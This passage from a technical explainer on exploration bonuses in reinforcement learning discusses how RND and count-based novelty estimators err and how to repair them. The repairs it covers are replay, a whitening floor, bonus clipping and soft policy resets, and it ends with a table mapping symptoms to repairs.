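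Replay addresses forgetting, and Lobel and colleagues have some evidence for it. With a short memory, frames from frequently visited states dropped out of the training data and eventually looked new again. A run of Montezuma's Revenge lasts 50 million steps, so a memory of 1 million frames covers the last 2% of a run and one of 20 million covers 40%. Over six runs, the 20-million-frame memory scored better than a 5-million-frame one, but the experiment compared game scores, not how far old frames' bonuses rose.

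A large memory often harms the part of the agent that learns the value of actions, because old data comes from old policies. Lobel and colleagues avoid this by keeping two memories, a small one for the agent and a large one for the novelty estimator. They suggest saving space by discarding frames from well-known states more often, but haven't tried it.

Designers can replay raw frames to an RND predictor in the same way, recomputing the target's outputs as the whitening statistics change. The extra training also lowers the predictor's error on other frames similar to the stored ones, so false familiarity may increase.

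#### Whitening with a floor

A minimum standard deviation would stop whitening from amplifying faint, rare changes. Suppose a pixel differs by two shades of gray in 1% of frames. Its standard deviation is about 0.2, so its whitened value in those frames is 9.9, which clipping reduces to the limit of 5. With a minimum standard deviation of two shades, the whitened value would be about 1. A pixel that changes by 100 shades in 1% of frames would still reach the limit.

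This would reduce false novelty from faint counters but not from bright ones, and it could hide a faint change that matters. The papers on coin-flip counting, distributional RND and Fourier targets don't test whitening by itself, with or without a minimum.

#### Clipping the bonus

A cap limits the bonus for any one frame but doesn't correct the ranking of states. In the earlier example with 1,000 states, eight familiar states scored 1.2 and ten states with a single visit correctly scored 1. A cap of 1 gives all 18 the same bonus, which is still ten times what the eight familiar states should get. If the cap is much lower, the bonus no longer distinguishes new states from moderately familiar ones.

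Clipping makes sense when rare spikes destabilize training or overwhelm the game's reward. It doesn't help against a small error that persists. There seems to be no published test of whether clipping reduces exploitation.

#### Resetting the policy

Sometimes the estimator's scores have changed and the policy hasn't yet adapted. Diaz-Bone and colleagues use soft resets, which periodically mix a small share of fresh random weights into the exploring policy and the network that estimates its future novelty. In a U-shaped maze with no rewards, stronger resets led to wider coverage. Without resets, more and more neurons became inactive and the policy eventually stalled. Resets don't correct errors in the novelty scores, so a better-functioning policy might also find those errors faster.

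### What a higher task score leaves open

The evidence for most of these repairs is a higher game score or success rate, which doesn't show that the policy exploits the estimator less. The Fourier agent's steady progress in Montezuma's Revenge could mean that it ranks rooms better, or only that its bonus takes longer to fade. Lobel and colleagues come closest to separating the two, because they also measured how accurate the counts were. But they didn't train a policy on the true counts, so they couldn't measure whether the RND agent spent too much time in the states that RND overrated.

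A designer can test a repair by repeating the visit comparison. In the earlier invented example, the RND agents spent 52% of their steps in overrated places and the count-rewarded agents 23%. A repair that lowers the RND agents' share to 28% has removed most of the exploitation, even if the game score doesn't change.

The repaired estimator makes its own errors, in different places. After the repair, the designer should therefore make a new list of overrated places and compare the policy's visits to places on both the old and new lists. With only the old list, a policy that had moved from the animated water to a flickering lamp would appear to be fixed.

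### From symptom to repair

| Symptom | Likely error | First repair | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with the same visit count get very different scores | The score depends on more than visits | Coin-flip counting | Plot the new scores against 1/√N |
| Unvisited rooms score as low as familiar ones | The predictor extrapolates the target too well | Fourier target | Score frames from rooms the agent cannot enter |
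| Frames score unevenly before any training | The score depends on contrast or on one random target | Distributional RND | Compare dark and bright frames under untrained networks |
| Old frames score higher after the policy leaves, while the target stays put | Forgetting | Replay old frames | Log the stored frames' scores again |
| Old frames score higher after encoder updates | Feature drift | Freeze the encoder, or discount old counts if the method counts | Compare the old and new feature vectors |
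| New frames from one familiar place keep scoring high | Endless irrelevant variation | Features that ignore it, or a wider bandwidth | Train a fresh predictor and score held-back frames |
| A fresh predictor can't fit its own training frames | Too little capacity | A larger predictor | Repeat the test, then look for new false familiarity |
| The score jumps when a faint counter changes | Whitening amplifies rare changes | A minimum standard deviation | Rescore the same frames with and without it |
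| A few huge bonuses destabilize training | Outliers in the score | Clip the bonus | Confirm that new rooms still earn more than familiar ones |
| The bonus fades before the policy learns the route to a new room | The predictor trains too fast | Train it on fewer frames | Track the new room's score from visit to visit |
| Scores match the counts, but the policy still lingers | The bonus is too large, or the policy lags behind it | A smaller bonus, then soft resets | Train a policy on true counts and see whether it lingers too |
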